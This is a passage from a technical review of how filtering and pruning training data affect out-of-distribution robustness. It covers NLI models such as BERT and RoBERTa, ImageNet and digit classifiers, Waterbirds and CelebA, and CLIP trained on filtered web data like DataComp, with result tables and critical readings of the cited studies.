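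RoBERTa had less to gain than BERT on both tests. Weighted product of experts added 12.6 points to BERT's overall HANS accuracy and 4.1 to RoBERTa's, because RoBERTa started 22 points higher. Ravuru and Srivastava also found that the two models use different shortcuts. They used a language model to remove each of ten suspected shortcuts from sentence pairs without changing the correct label, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on a rare pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis "never" or "no", although of the ten it was the most strongly associated with its label. Deleting examples with that pattern would shrink the training set and probably have no other effect.

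Current language models start higher still, with GPT-4o, for example, scoring 88% on HANS without fine-tuning in Honda and Oka's tests. The filtering experiments on SNLI and MultiNLI described here all used RoBERTa or a smaller version of it, and the 2026 comparison of debiasing methods used large language models only to find and check shortcuts, not as classifiers. These results therefore don't show whether filtering the fine-tuning data of a large language model would improve its NLI accuracy. If the pattern from BERT to RoBERTa continues, any gain on HANS would be small, and a gain would be easier to detect on Adversarial NLI.

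## Results for image classifiers trained on filtered labelled data

For image classifiers, filtering has usually lowered accuracy on new kinds of images. Training on AFLite's subset of ImageNet instead of the full dataset halved EfficientNet-B7's score on ImageNet-A, and filtering also made a digit classifier less accurate on digits from other sources. The clear gains come from datasets with one strong, known artifact, such as Waterbirds. Even on these datasets, the gains depend on the filter's selection method and how much data it keeps.

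### AFLite on ImageNet

Le Bras and colleagues tested two sizes of EfficientNet on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | EfficientNet-B5 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet | 16.5 | 20.6 |
| Random 40% | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| AFLite's 40% | 7.2 | 10.4 |

Choosing the images with AFLite instead of at random added 1.3 points for B5 and 1.9 for B7. This recovered about an eighth and a sixth of the points lost by training on the smaller dataset, so both filtered models were still nine or ten points below the full-data models. The ImageNet-A scores contradict Le Bras and colleagues, who write in their introduction that models trained on filtered data generalise substantially better than models trained on the original datasets, and cite the ImageNet experiments among the evidence. The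 improvement of about two points that they report for B7 is over the model trained on the random subset.

Even AFLite's lead over the random subset is uncertain. For B7 the lead is 1.9 points, with a standard error of about half a point on 7,500 test images, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it. But Le Bras and colleagues don't report how much ImageNet scores varied between training runs. AFLite's subset may also have been larger, since the paper's appendix implies it was half of ImageNet, while the random one was 40%. Going from 40% to 100% of the data added 12.1 points for B7, or about two points for each extra tenth of the dataset if the gain was spread evenly. One extra tenth would then account for AFLite's entire lead. The same calculation for B5 gives 1.8 points, again more than AFLite's lead.

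The full-data models also trained for more steps, which may have added to their lead. Every EfficientNet trained for 350 epochs with 4,096 images per step, or about 109,000 steps on the full dataset and 44,000 on 40% of it. A model trained on 40% of the images would need 875 epochs to take as many steps.

We can't calculate effective robustness from the published scores because it requires the filtered model's accuracy on the ordinary validation set, and the only ImageNet accuracies for models trained on AFLite's subset appear to come from the filtered validation set. We therefore can't tell whether the filtered model relies less on artifacts or is just a slightly better classifier than the model trained on a random subset. For B7, cutting ImageNet to a random 40% lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 points and ImageNet-A accuracy by 12.1, or about 2.2 points on ImageNet-A for each ordinary point.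 At that rate, if AFLite's subset raised ordinary accuracy from the random subset's 78.8% to 79.7%, we would expect ImageNet-A accuracy to rise by about 1.9 points even if the model used the same cues.

Le Bras and colleagues suggest two reasons why filtering worked better on language. RoBERTa had already learned a great deal from pretraining, while EfficientNet was trained from scratch. ImageNet also has many more classes, so a small subset is less likely to cover them well. A third of SNLI still has about 60,000 pairs per label, but 40% of ImageNet has only about 500 images per class.

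### AFLite on handwritten digits

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared AFLite with other ways of changing how a model trains. For image classification, they trained a small network on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of black-and-white handwritten digits. The OOD tests were MNIST-M (coloured digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and SYNTH (computer-generated digits). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

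| Training | MNIST | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYNTH | OOD mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST only | 98.40 | 58.09 | 33.85 | 45.94 | 45.96 |
| With a second digit dataset | 98.54 | 59.79 | 33.87 | 48.42 | 47.36 |
| With adversarial augmentation | 99.30 | 67.94 | 42.55 | 48.95 | 53.15 |
| With random convolutions | 98.86 | 87.67 | 54.95 | 63.37 | 68.66 |
| Filtered with AFLite | 95.27 | 51.04 | 22.07 | 27.83 | 33.65 |

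AFLite lowered accuracy on all three OOD sets, by an average of 12.3 points. According to the paper's discussion, the filter removed 90% of the images, which would leave about 1,000 for training.

Gokhale and colleagues also compared filtered and random subsets containing 10% to 100% of the data, and the random subsets gave higher OOD accuracy. On ImageNet-A, however, selecting images with AFLite seemed to help a little.

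The MNIST training images probably have too little variety in colour and background for any subset to help. A model cannot learn from black-and-white images that colour is irrelevant. Random convolutions add that variety by passing each image through a randomly chosen filter that changes its colours and textures, which raised accuracy on MNIST-M by almost 30 points. AFLite could only select from the black-and-white digits, and it probably kept the oddly written ones.

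Gokhale and colleagues also tried AFLite on an artificial dataset of two classes arranged in concentric circles. A fifth of the points formed two clusters that linked one class to the left side and the other to the right. AFLite removed both clusters, as intended, but OOD accuracy fell. This is weak evidence against filtering, because the classifier they trained could only draw a straight line, which can't separate the circles, so it had almost nothing left to learn once the clusters were gone.

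### Question answering and NLI in the same comparison

AFLite works on classification, so Gokhale and colleagues adapted it for question answering, where a model finds the answer in a passage. They split the training questions into ten parts and trained ten models, each leaving out a different part. Each model then predicted the answers in its left-out part from the passages without the questions. They kept the 10% of examples with the worst predictions.

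A BERT model trained on those examples found the exact answer 21.4% of the time on average across six other question-answering datasets, compared with 32.9% when trained on the full training set. In-distribution accuracy fell from 63.8% to 49.6%. The experiment did not include a random 10% of the training set for comparison, so the smaller dataset may explain some or all of the loss.

The paper reports a gain for NLI, but this does not independently confirm the AFLite results. Its ten out-of-distribution scores for ordinary training are identical to those in Le Bras and colleagues' table, as are nine of its ten scores for filtering. The tenth, for predicate-argument structure, is 68.9% instead of 69.9%. Filtering raises the average over the ten tests from 61.7% to 65.8%, but only because of HANS.

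The sizes of the filtered datasets don't match either. Gokhale and colleagues describe keeping 10% of SNLI, but the out-of-distribution scores in Le Bras and colleagues' table came from a model trained on a third of it. The in-distribution score of 62.6% matches the score RoBERTa got on AFLite-filtered SNLI after training on 92,000 filtered pairs, about a sixth of the dataset.

The filtered model's score of 62.6% makes filtering look far worse in-distribution than it probably is. The unfiltered model scored 89.6%, so filtering appears to lower accuracy by 27 points. But Gokhale and colleagues also tested both models on SNLI test pairs that a program had altered in six ways. On one set of altered pairs, made with a tool called CheckList, the unfiltered model scored 89.4%, almost the same as on the originals. The filtered model scored 72.3% on that set, nearly ten points higher than its supposed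 score on the originals. It is much more likely that the 62.6% came from a harder test set than that the alterations made the task easier for only the filtered model.

The alterations revealed a weakness in the filtered model, which averaged 64.3% across all six, compared with 79.7% for the unfiltered model. However, they are small changes to SNLI's own test pairs, so they measure stability and in-distribution accuracy more than transfer to new data.

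### Pruning ImageNet to save computing time

Most work on filtering ImageNet aims to reduce training costs without losing ordinary accuracy. It can still show whether a score picks better images than random selection. He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, propose a score closely related to the variability measure in dataset cartography. As before, p_e is the probability of the true label after epoch e. For each run of J epochs starting at epoch k, they compute the standard deviation U_k of those J probabilities, then average over all the starting points:

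U = average over k of U_k, where U_k = standard deviation of p_k, p_{k+1}, ..., p_{k+J−1}.

They set J to 10 and trained for 300 epochs. A probability that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over training varies a lot overall but barely changes within any ten epochs, so its U is low. A probability that keeps jumping up and down has a high U. U therefore distinguishes gradual learning from fluctuation, which ordinary variability can't do.

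He et al. trained a Swin-T, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet with 25% to 50% of the data removed. EL2N, one of the scores they compared, measures the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the true label, so a high EL2N means a large error. The table shows percentage accuracy on the ordinary validation set. Training on the full dataset gives 79.58%.

| Images kept | 25% removed | 30% removed | 40% removed | 50% removed |
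|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.82 | 77.18 | 75.93 | 74.54 |
| Most forgotten | 78.70 | 78.27 | 77.55 | 74.32 |
| Highest EL2N | 78.51 | 78.15 | 75.87 | 71.10 |
| Highest dynamic uncertainty | 79.54 | 79.14 | 78.49 | 77.64 |

Removing a quarter of ImageNet by dynamic uncertainty barely lowered accuracy. When half was removed, accuracy was 3.1 points higher than with a random subset, but 1.9 points lower than with the full dataset. A well-chosen subset can therefore beat a random one on ordinary accuracy by much more than the 0.9 points that would explain AFLite's lead on ImageNet-A. Keeping the images with the largest errors worked fairly well when He and colleagues removed a quarter of the data, but at 50% it was worse than choosing at random.

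Cartography's variability measure did badly on ImageNet. When He and colleagues calculated variability once, from the first five or six epochs as in the NLI experiments, and removed a quarter of the images, accuracy was 75.05%, nearly three percentage points below random selection. Fine-tuning RoBERTa takes only about that many epochs, but a Swin-T has barely begun to learn by then. Researchers using cartography on a model trained from scratch should measure variability over much more of the run.

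The paper has one out-of-distribution experiment, on ImageNet-O, whose images belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. He and colleagues measured how well a model's outputs distinguish these images from those of known classes, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 16.7% for guessing and 100% for perfect detection. Training on all the images gave 21.98%. The score was 22.51% with 25% of the training images removed, 22.61% with 30%, 21.97% with 40% and 21.85% with 50%.

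He and colleagues suggest that the small rise at 30% comes from less overfitting to easy and noisy images. But the experiment had no random subset for comparison, so removing any 30% might have had the same effect. ImageNet-O tests whether a model can detect unknown classes, which is a different ability from recognising a known object in an unusual setting, so even a clear gain on it would not show that a filtered model would do better on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet.

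### Classes that a filter abandons

A classifier trained on filtered data can have high average accuracy but do poorly on particular classes. In *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024), selecting by dynamic uncertainty gave some of the best average accuracies on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, but very poor accuracy on the worst class. When a tenth of the data was left, the filter had removed some classes completely. It removed the most images from classes that were already difficult for the model, probably because their images stayed hard throughout training and so had low uncertainty.

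Vysogorets and colleagues propose a simple remedy. They train a preliminary model on all the data and measure its error rate for each class on held-out images. They then give larger quotas to classes with higher error rates and choose images at random within each class.

They explain the idea with two classes of equal size on a number line. One is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the other on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The dividing point with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. If the training set has twice as many examples of the wide class, the best dividing point moves towards the narrow class, and both error rates become 9.1%. Removing the most typical examples of each class takes more from the narrow class but leaves the dividing point roughly where it was.

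In their image experiments, quotas with random selection reduced the differences between classes, even compared with training on the full dataset, but lowered average accuracy somewhat. This is another reason to compare a filter with a random subset that has the same class proportions.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds and CelebA can test filtering against a known artifact. In Waterbirds, a model classifies birds as land birds or water birds. The dataset's makers pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, and in the training set the background usually matches the bird. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that this set is 73% land birds on land and 22% water birds on water, with 4% and 1% in the two mismatched groups. CelebA has photographs of celebrities, labelled blond or not blond. Its training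 set is 44% non-blond women, 41% non-blond men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men, so a model can learn to associate blond hair with women.

The main score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model does worst on. A model that relies on the background will label most land birds on water as water birds, which lowers its average accuracy slightly but its worst-group accuracy a lot. The score measures reliance on one artifact and gives little information about how well the model transfers to other birds, cameras or places.

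In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several filters on eight image datasets and two text datasets with known artifacts. A coreset is a small subset meant to stand in for the full dataset. They trained for more epochs on smaller subsets so that every model took the same number of steps. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for some of the image datasets. For these results, they kept 40% of the data and used EL2N to identify hard and easy examples. The artifact is the digit's colour in coloured MNIST and the background in MetaShift and UrbanCars-B.

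| Dataset | Random | Balanced by group | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 30.2 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 71.1 | 38.3 | 79.0 |
| Coloured MNIST | 62.0 | 84.4 | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 58.6 |
| UrbanCars-B | 44.8 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 15.6 |

Training on the hardest examples beat random selection on six of the eight image datasets, tied on one and did much worse on CelebA. On the two text datasets, including MultiNLI, it lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 14 points. The published table has no scores for the full datasets, so it shows only that hard examples are often better than random ones.

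The filter improves results on Waterbirds because it keeps images with large errors, and a model that has learned to use the background makes its largest errors on birds with mismatched backgrounds. Balancing the groups has the same effect more directly and gives even better results, but it requires a group label for every image. Dharmasiri and colleagues, citing Idrissi and colleagues (2022), note that simple balancing is already competitive with more elaborate methods when such labels exist.

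The CelebA result may have more to do with how often the model predicts "blond" than with gender. Dharmasiri and colleagues tried to represent each class equally in every subset, as far as the data allowed. Blond people make up only 15% of CelebA, so if equal representation meant equal numbers, a 40% subset had to include all of them, and the filters differed only in which non-blond people they kept. The hardest images labelled non-blond would include people with light brown hair and mislabelled blond people. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) reports that CelebA has some wrong labels. A model trained on these hard images would predict "blond" less often, and its accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, could fall sharply. Training on the easiest non-blond people, who have obviously dark hair, would have the opposite effect.

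### When the subset is very small

Dharmasiri and colleagues used the ratio P(a | y) / P(a) to measure how strongly each label y is linked to each artifact a in a subset, and took the highest ratio as the subset's bias level. A value of 1 would mean no link. In UrbanCars-C, where the artifact is an object that appears alongside the car, the bias level was 1.92 for a random tenth of the data, 1.54 for the hardest tenth and 2.0 for the easiest tenth.

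A lower bias level did not guarantee better worst-group accuracy. Training on the hardest images gave better worst-group accuracy than training on random ones only when the subset exceeded about 10% of the data for Waterbirds and 40% for MetaShift. To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets with identical numbers from each group, so that the artifact was equally common in each, and varied only the difficulty of the images within the groups. Choosing the hardest images in each group gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random.

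Hard examples are therefore more likely to contradict the artifact, but they are also more likely to be mislabelled or too unusual to teach the model much. In very small subsets, the harm can outweigh the benefit. Leaving out the hardest 3% of images before selecting the subset helped at the sizes where the plain method had collapsed, such as 2% and 5% of Waterbirds.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, try to separate the two kinds of difficulty, so that a common bird on the wrong background and an unusual bird on the right one no longer look equally hard. Their method doesn't need group labels:

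1. They train a first model that concentrates on the easiest images. After each epoch, every image gets the weight exp(−loss / median loss), so an image with almost no loss has a weight near 1 and one with three times the median loss has a weight of 0.05. This model learns mainly the background.
2. They freeze the first model and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to the second model's outputs. The second model gains little from repeating what the background already explains, so it has to learn about the bird.
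3. They average each model's loss on every image over its training. The first average measures how misleading the background is, the second how difficult the bird is.
4. They fill the subset with images that have misleading backgrounds. If there is room left, they add images with ordinary backgrounds, spread across the range of bird difficulty when the subset is small.

The table compares worst-group accuracy in per cent for 10% subsets and for the full dataset, averaged over three runs.

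| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Hardest 10% by EL2N | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Group-balanced 10% | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Fazla and Hashemi's 10% | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

On Waterbirds, training on Fazla and Hashemi's subset, a tenth of the data, raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 11 points over the full dataset, while a random subset of the same size lowered it by 19. Keeping the hardest tenth of the images also beat the full dataset on Waterbirds, but did far worse than random selection on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. In Dharmasiri and colleagues' earlier experiments, keeping the hardest images beat random selection on both of those datasets when the subset was four times as large.

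A 10% subset can work so well on Waterbirds because mismatched birds make up about 5% of the training images. If the subset includes all of them, half of its images are mismatched, so the background no longer predicts the label. In a 40% subset, at most an eighth of the images can be mismatched, which may be one reason group balancing scored 83.3% at that size in one study and 92.7% with a 10% subset in the other. Deleting more of the matched images weakens the artifact further, provided enough images remain for the model to learn to recognise the birds.

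The choice of which matched images to keep also matters. Fazla and Hashemi cite a finding by Mulchandani and Kim (2025) that a small number of images with an easy artifact and a difficult object, such as a partly hidden water bird on open water, can be enough to make a model rely on the artifact. EL2N gives such an image a low score because the model uses the background to classify it correctly, so the score doesn't distinguish it from a clear photograph of the same bird. Fazla and Hashemi's second score can distinguish the two, and for larger subsets their method leaves out the matched images with the most difficult birds.

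On Waterbirds, training on Fazla and Hashemi's subset raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy to 92.8%, from 98.0% with the full dataset. Keeping every image and balancing the groups during training, which requires group labels, gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.0% and an average of 98.2%. Compared with that method, deleting images until the groups were balanced raised worst-group accuracy by 2.7 points but lowered the average by 4.5.

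## Results for image-text models trained on filtered web data

Filtering gives much larger gains on image-text pairs collected from the web than on labelled images. In one experiment on a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, training on a filtered 11% instead of the whole pool raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 63.1%. But web filters mainly remove bad examples, not easy ones, and some favour images that resemble the test sets. Higher accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that the model relies less on artifacts.

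### How CLIP learns

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that does the same for a text. In training, it receives a batch of images with their captions and adjusts both networks so that each image's vector is closer to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions. *Filter Like You Test* (2025), which proposes a new learned filter, gives the loss for image i in a batch of B pairs as

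loss(i) = −log [ exp(τ u_i·v_i) / Σ_j exp(τ u_i·v_j) ],

where u_i is the vector of image i, v_j is the vector of caption j, and τ is a scale that the model learns. A matching term compares each caption with all the images, and the total loss is the average of the two. To classify a photograph, someone writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and CLIP picks the class whose caption is closest to the image. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no training on the labelled dataset.

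OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, which it gathered using 500,000 web queries and never released, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). Other researchers therefore train on LAION or on their own selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

### The main filters

Many web captions barely describe their images. If a photograph of a dog has the caption "free delivery", training on the pair teaches the model nothing useful about dogs. AFLite removes easy examples, whereas the most common web filter keeps the pairs that an existing CLIP model matches easily. In principle, this could strengthen an artifact. If the existing model recognises polar bears partly by the snow, it will give a lower score to a correctly captioned polar bear on grass, and the filter is more likely to remove that pair.

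This common filter computes the cosine similarity between the image vector u and the caption vector v,

similarity = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and keeps the pair if the result is above a threshold. The makers of LAION-2B, a set of about two billion pairs, kept English captions with a similarity above 0.28.

Another filter selects images by their closeness to ImageNet. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, describe one that works as follows:

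1. Remove pairs whose captions are very short or not in English.
2. Turn every remaining image into a vector with one of OpenAI's CLIP models, and sort the vectors into 100,000 clusters.
3. For each ImageNet training image, find the nearest cluster.
4. Keep all the pairs in the clusters found this way.

A data filtering network is a model trained specifically to score image-text pairs. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) started from a small OpenAI CLIP model and trained it on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet and two sets of captioned photographs, and used it to keep the 15% of the web pool with the highest similarity scores.

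A more accurate image classifier is not necessarily a better data filter. Fang and colleagues found that a model with about 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's model could filter just as well. The quality of the filter's own training data mattered more. Replacing even a small part of a clean set of 10 million image-text pairs with raw web pairs made the filter much worse, although its ImageNet accuracy fell only gradually.

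### DataComp

Gadre and colleagues built a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, and drew smaller pools from it at random, so that researchers could compare filters. Everyone using a given pool trains the same model with the same settings. Gadre and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the test images before releasing the pool, so copies of those images are unlikely to explain the gains.

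The number of pairs processed during training is also fixed. For the pool of 1.28 billion pairs, the model processes 1.28 billion pairs whatever the size of the training set. It processes each pair once if it trains on the whole pool and ten times if it trains on a tenth of it.

The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent for this pool. "Shifted" is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ObjectNet. VTAB is a collection of varied image tasks, of which DataComp uses 13.

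| Training data | Pairs (millions) | Passes | ImageNet | Shifted | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,280 | 1 | 45.9 | 37.8 | 42.6 |
| Random 25% | 320 | 4 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 42.4 |
| Random 10% | 128 | 10 | 42.6 | 35.0 | 41.7 |
| Random 1% | 12.8 | 100 | 13.5 | 11.8 | 21.9 |
| Top 10% by similarity | 128 | 10 | 52.8 | 44.4 | 48.2 |
| Top 30% by similarity | 384 | 3.3 | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.8 |
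| Close to ImageNet | 294 | 4.4 | 57.2 | 45.4 | 48.3 |
| Top 30% and close to ImageNet | 140 | 9 | 63.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |

Cutting the pool to a random tenth lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on ImageNet and 2.8 on the shifted sets. Choosing about as many pairs with both filters instead of at random raised accuracy by 20.5 and 15.8 points, so the filtered set did much better than the whole pool. On labelled ImageNet, by contrast, choosing images with AFLite had recovered only a small part of the ImageNet-A accuracy lost by using less data.

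One reason for the difference is the size of the pool. A tenth of it is still 128 million pairs, a hundred times as many images as ImageNet. The fixed amount of computing also favours filtering, because a model that trains on the whole pool once uses many of its steps on useless pairs. DataComp therefore shows that filtering is worthwhile for a given amount of computing, but not that the removed pairs would do harm if the model could train without a limit on computing.

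Repetition limits how strict a filter should be. The top 10% of pairs by similarity did worse than the top 30%, either because the model saw each pair ten times or because the smaller set had less variety. The random 1%, which the model saw a hundred times, did far worse than anything else in the table.

Filtering gave a smaller gain on the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs. The table gives results that Gadre and colleagues and Fang and colleagues reported for CLIP ViT-L/14 models, each of which processed about 12.8 billion pairs. DataComp-1B is the output of DataComp's two filters combined, and Fang and colleagues selected DFN-2B from the same pool.

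| Training data | ImageNet | Shifted | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 72.3 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| LAION-2B | 73.1 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 75.5 | 64.9 | 58.6 |
| Top 30% by similarity | 76.4 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| DataComp-1B | 79.2 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| DFN-2B | 81.4 | 68.8 | 65.6 |

DFN-2B benefits from the 357 million verified pairs used to train its filter, which are not in the pool. To test whether training on those pairs directly would work better, Fang and colleagues added them to a set filtered with OpenAI's model. A ViT-L/14 trained on the combined set scored 77.4% on ImageNet and 65.4% on the shifted sets, well below the scores for DFN-2B. The verified pairs were therefore more useful for training the filter than as extra training data.

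Accuracy on the shifted sets rose along with ImageNet accuracy. Gadre and colleagues found that CLIP models trained with different filters fall along a single trend, which lies above the trend for models trained on ImageNet. So the filters made CLIP a better classifier in general but did little to improve its effective robustness.

### Changing the source of the data

The source of the training data can change effective robustness. OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose about 12. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* examined five possible causes of this difference: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the loss function.

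The paper tested the effect of captions by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. A CLIP model trained on these images and texts had about the same effective robustness as an ordinary classifier trained on the same images with their labels. Both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP, so learning from language was not enough to make a model robust.

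A second experiment instead removed the captions from a dataset of 15 million captioned Flickr images known to produce robust CLIP models. The researchers first trained a network on the images alone, teaching it to match altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained with all the captions.

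Changing the prompts or the loss function also made little or no difference to effective robustness, and earlier work had ruled out the number of images. That left the distribution of the training images as the main cause. This is encouraging for people who select data, but the experiments compared different sources rather than filtered and unfiltered versions of one source.

In the paper's one filtering test, removing the Flickr texts that were not in English left 79% of the pairs and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 26.5%. In DataComp, keeping only English captions halved the pool of 1.28 billion pairs but raised accuracy from 45.9% to 50.0%. The Flickr texts already named the right class for 94% of the images, so the filter had few bad pairs to remove, and the dataset was too small to lose good pairs without hurting accuracy. The paper has no comparison with a random subset of the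 same size, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the smaller size alone.

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six sources of image-text pairs, including Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock photography site Shutterstock. Among models with the same ImageNet accuracy, those trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch and those trained on Reddit did best on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources followed the same trend.

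When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on 7.5 million image-text pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, its effective robustness was between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from each source alone. The same was true when they used all 30 million pairs, so adding the weaker source to the stronger one reduced effective robustness even though it doubled the data. Removing a whole source can therefore improve effective robustness on a particular test. But which source to remove depends on the test, because a source that is weak on sketches may be strong on unusual poses.

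### Filters that favour the test sets

A filter that favours ImageNet-like images may raise scores on ImageNet and its variants simply because it makes the training data more similar to the test data. The variants all use ImageNet's classes, so keeping more pictures of those classes could raise scores on every one of them. Tests with other classes help to show whether this explains the gains.

In DataComp's pool of 1.28 billion image-text pairs, selecting images close to ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy by 11.3 points compared with training on the whole pool, and selecting images similar to their captions raised it by 11.9. On VTAB, closeness to ImageNet added only 5.7 points, while caption similarity added 11.2. Using both filters instead of caption similarity alone added another 5.3 points on ImageNet but only 0.8 on VTAB.

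Fine-tuning a filter on ImageNet has a similar effect. Fang and colleagues compared their basic filtering network with one fine-tuned on ImageNet. They also tried adding the ImageNet images to the training data the basic network had selected. The table gives the accuracy of the CLIP models trained on each set.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | VTAB |
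|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic filter | 62.4 | 54.7 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 55.1 |
| Filter fine-tuned on ImageNet | 67.8 | 59.4 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 28.4 | 55.5 |
| Basic filter, plus ImageNet itself | 75.7 | 65.2 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 70.3 | 27.2 | 54.3 |

Adding ImageNet itself to the training data raised accuracy by more than 10 points on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. It hardly changed accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, and lowered it on ImageNet-R. Fine-tuning the filter gave smaller gains on ImageNet but raised accuracy on all the variants. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the selected data keep the variety of the web and so produce robust models.

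I think that conclusion is less general than it sounds, because fine-tuning the filter added 5.4 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 on VTAB. In a larger experiment, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.9% to 76.2% but slightly lowered both VTAB (from 60.4% to 59.8%) and the average over all 38 DataComp tasks (from 61.2% to 60.9%). The filter seems to have made CLIP better at recognising ImageNet's classes in many styles and settings, but not at image classification as a whole.

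An extreme version of such a filter uses the test images directly. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, started from 200 million LAION images and kept the 100 million most similar to ImageNet's validation set and five of its variants. Training on these images gave an average accuracy of 50.7% on those six sets, the same as training on all 200 million. Average accuracy was 43.7% with 100 million images chosen by a method that removes near-duplicates without using the test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues built the test-similar set for research and do not recommend it as a general way to prune data.

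Selecting training images by their similarity to ImageNet's test sets can lower accuracy on other tasks. Removing the most similar images raised accuracy on handwritten digits and house numbers in several cases, and removing the least similar images lowered it.

### Removing similar images or whole styles

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed training images similar to the test images to find out how much of CLIP's accuracy depends on them. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates in LAION-400M and 35% of those with no similar image there.

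This difference could arise because the duplicated sketches are of common, easily recognised objects, so they retrained CLIP on altered data. For each test image t, they measured its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet's training set,

s(t) = max over ImageNet training images x of similarity(t, x),

and deleted every LAION image whose similarity to t was greater than s(t). After this, no LAION image was closer to a test image than ImageNet's own training images were. The table shows zero-shot accuracy before and after they did this for all six test sets at once. They had added ImageNet's training images to LAION in both cases.

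| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 million images | 68.7 | 59.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 44.0 |
| Without 12.4 million similar images | 68.1 | 58.6 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

Accuracy fell by about six points on ImageNet-Sketch, five on ImageNet-R, and one or less on the other test sets. Judging by DataComp's random subsets, deleting 6% of the data at random would have barely changed accuracy, so similar images do explain part of CLIP's accuracy on drawings. But most of that accuracy remained. With only the images similar to ImageNet-Sketch removed, CLIP still scored 44.8% on that set, whereas a model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 14%.

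The experiment removed the training images most similar to the test images but left many other drawings. For a test sketch of a dog, for example, it would remove the most similar dog sketches but keep sketches of cats. Almost nine million of the remaining LAION images were just under the cut-off for similarity to ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 131,000 ImageNet training images. The similarity scores also came from a CLIP model, which may have missed some similar images.

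*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) went further by excluding renditions, such as drawings and paintings, from training altogether. It sorted part of LAION into 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. CLIP models trained only on natural images were much less accurate on renditions than models trained on equally large random subsets of LAION, at every training-set size tested. Replacing some of the natural images with renditions greatly changed accuracy on renditions, so CLIP's performance on them depends largely on whether the training data includes some.

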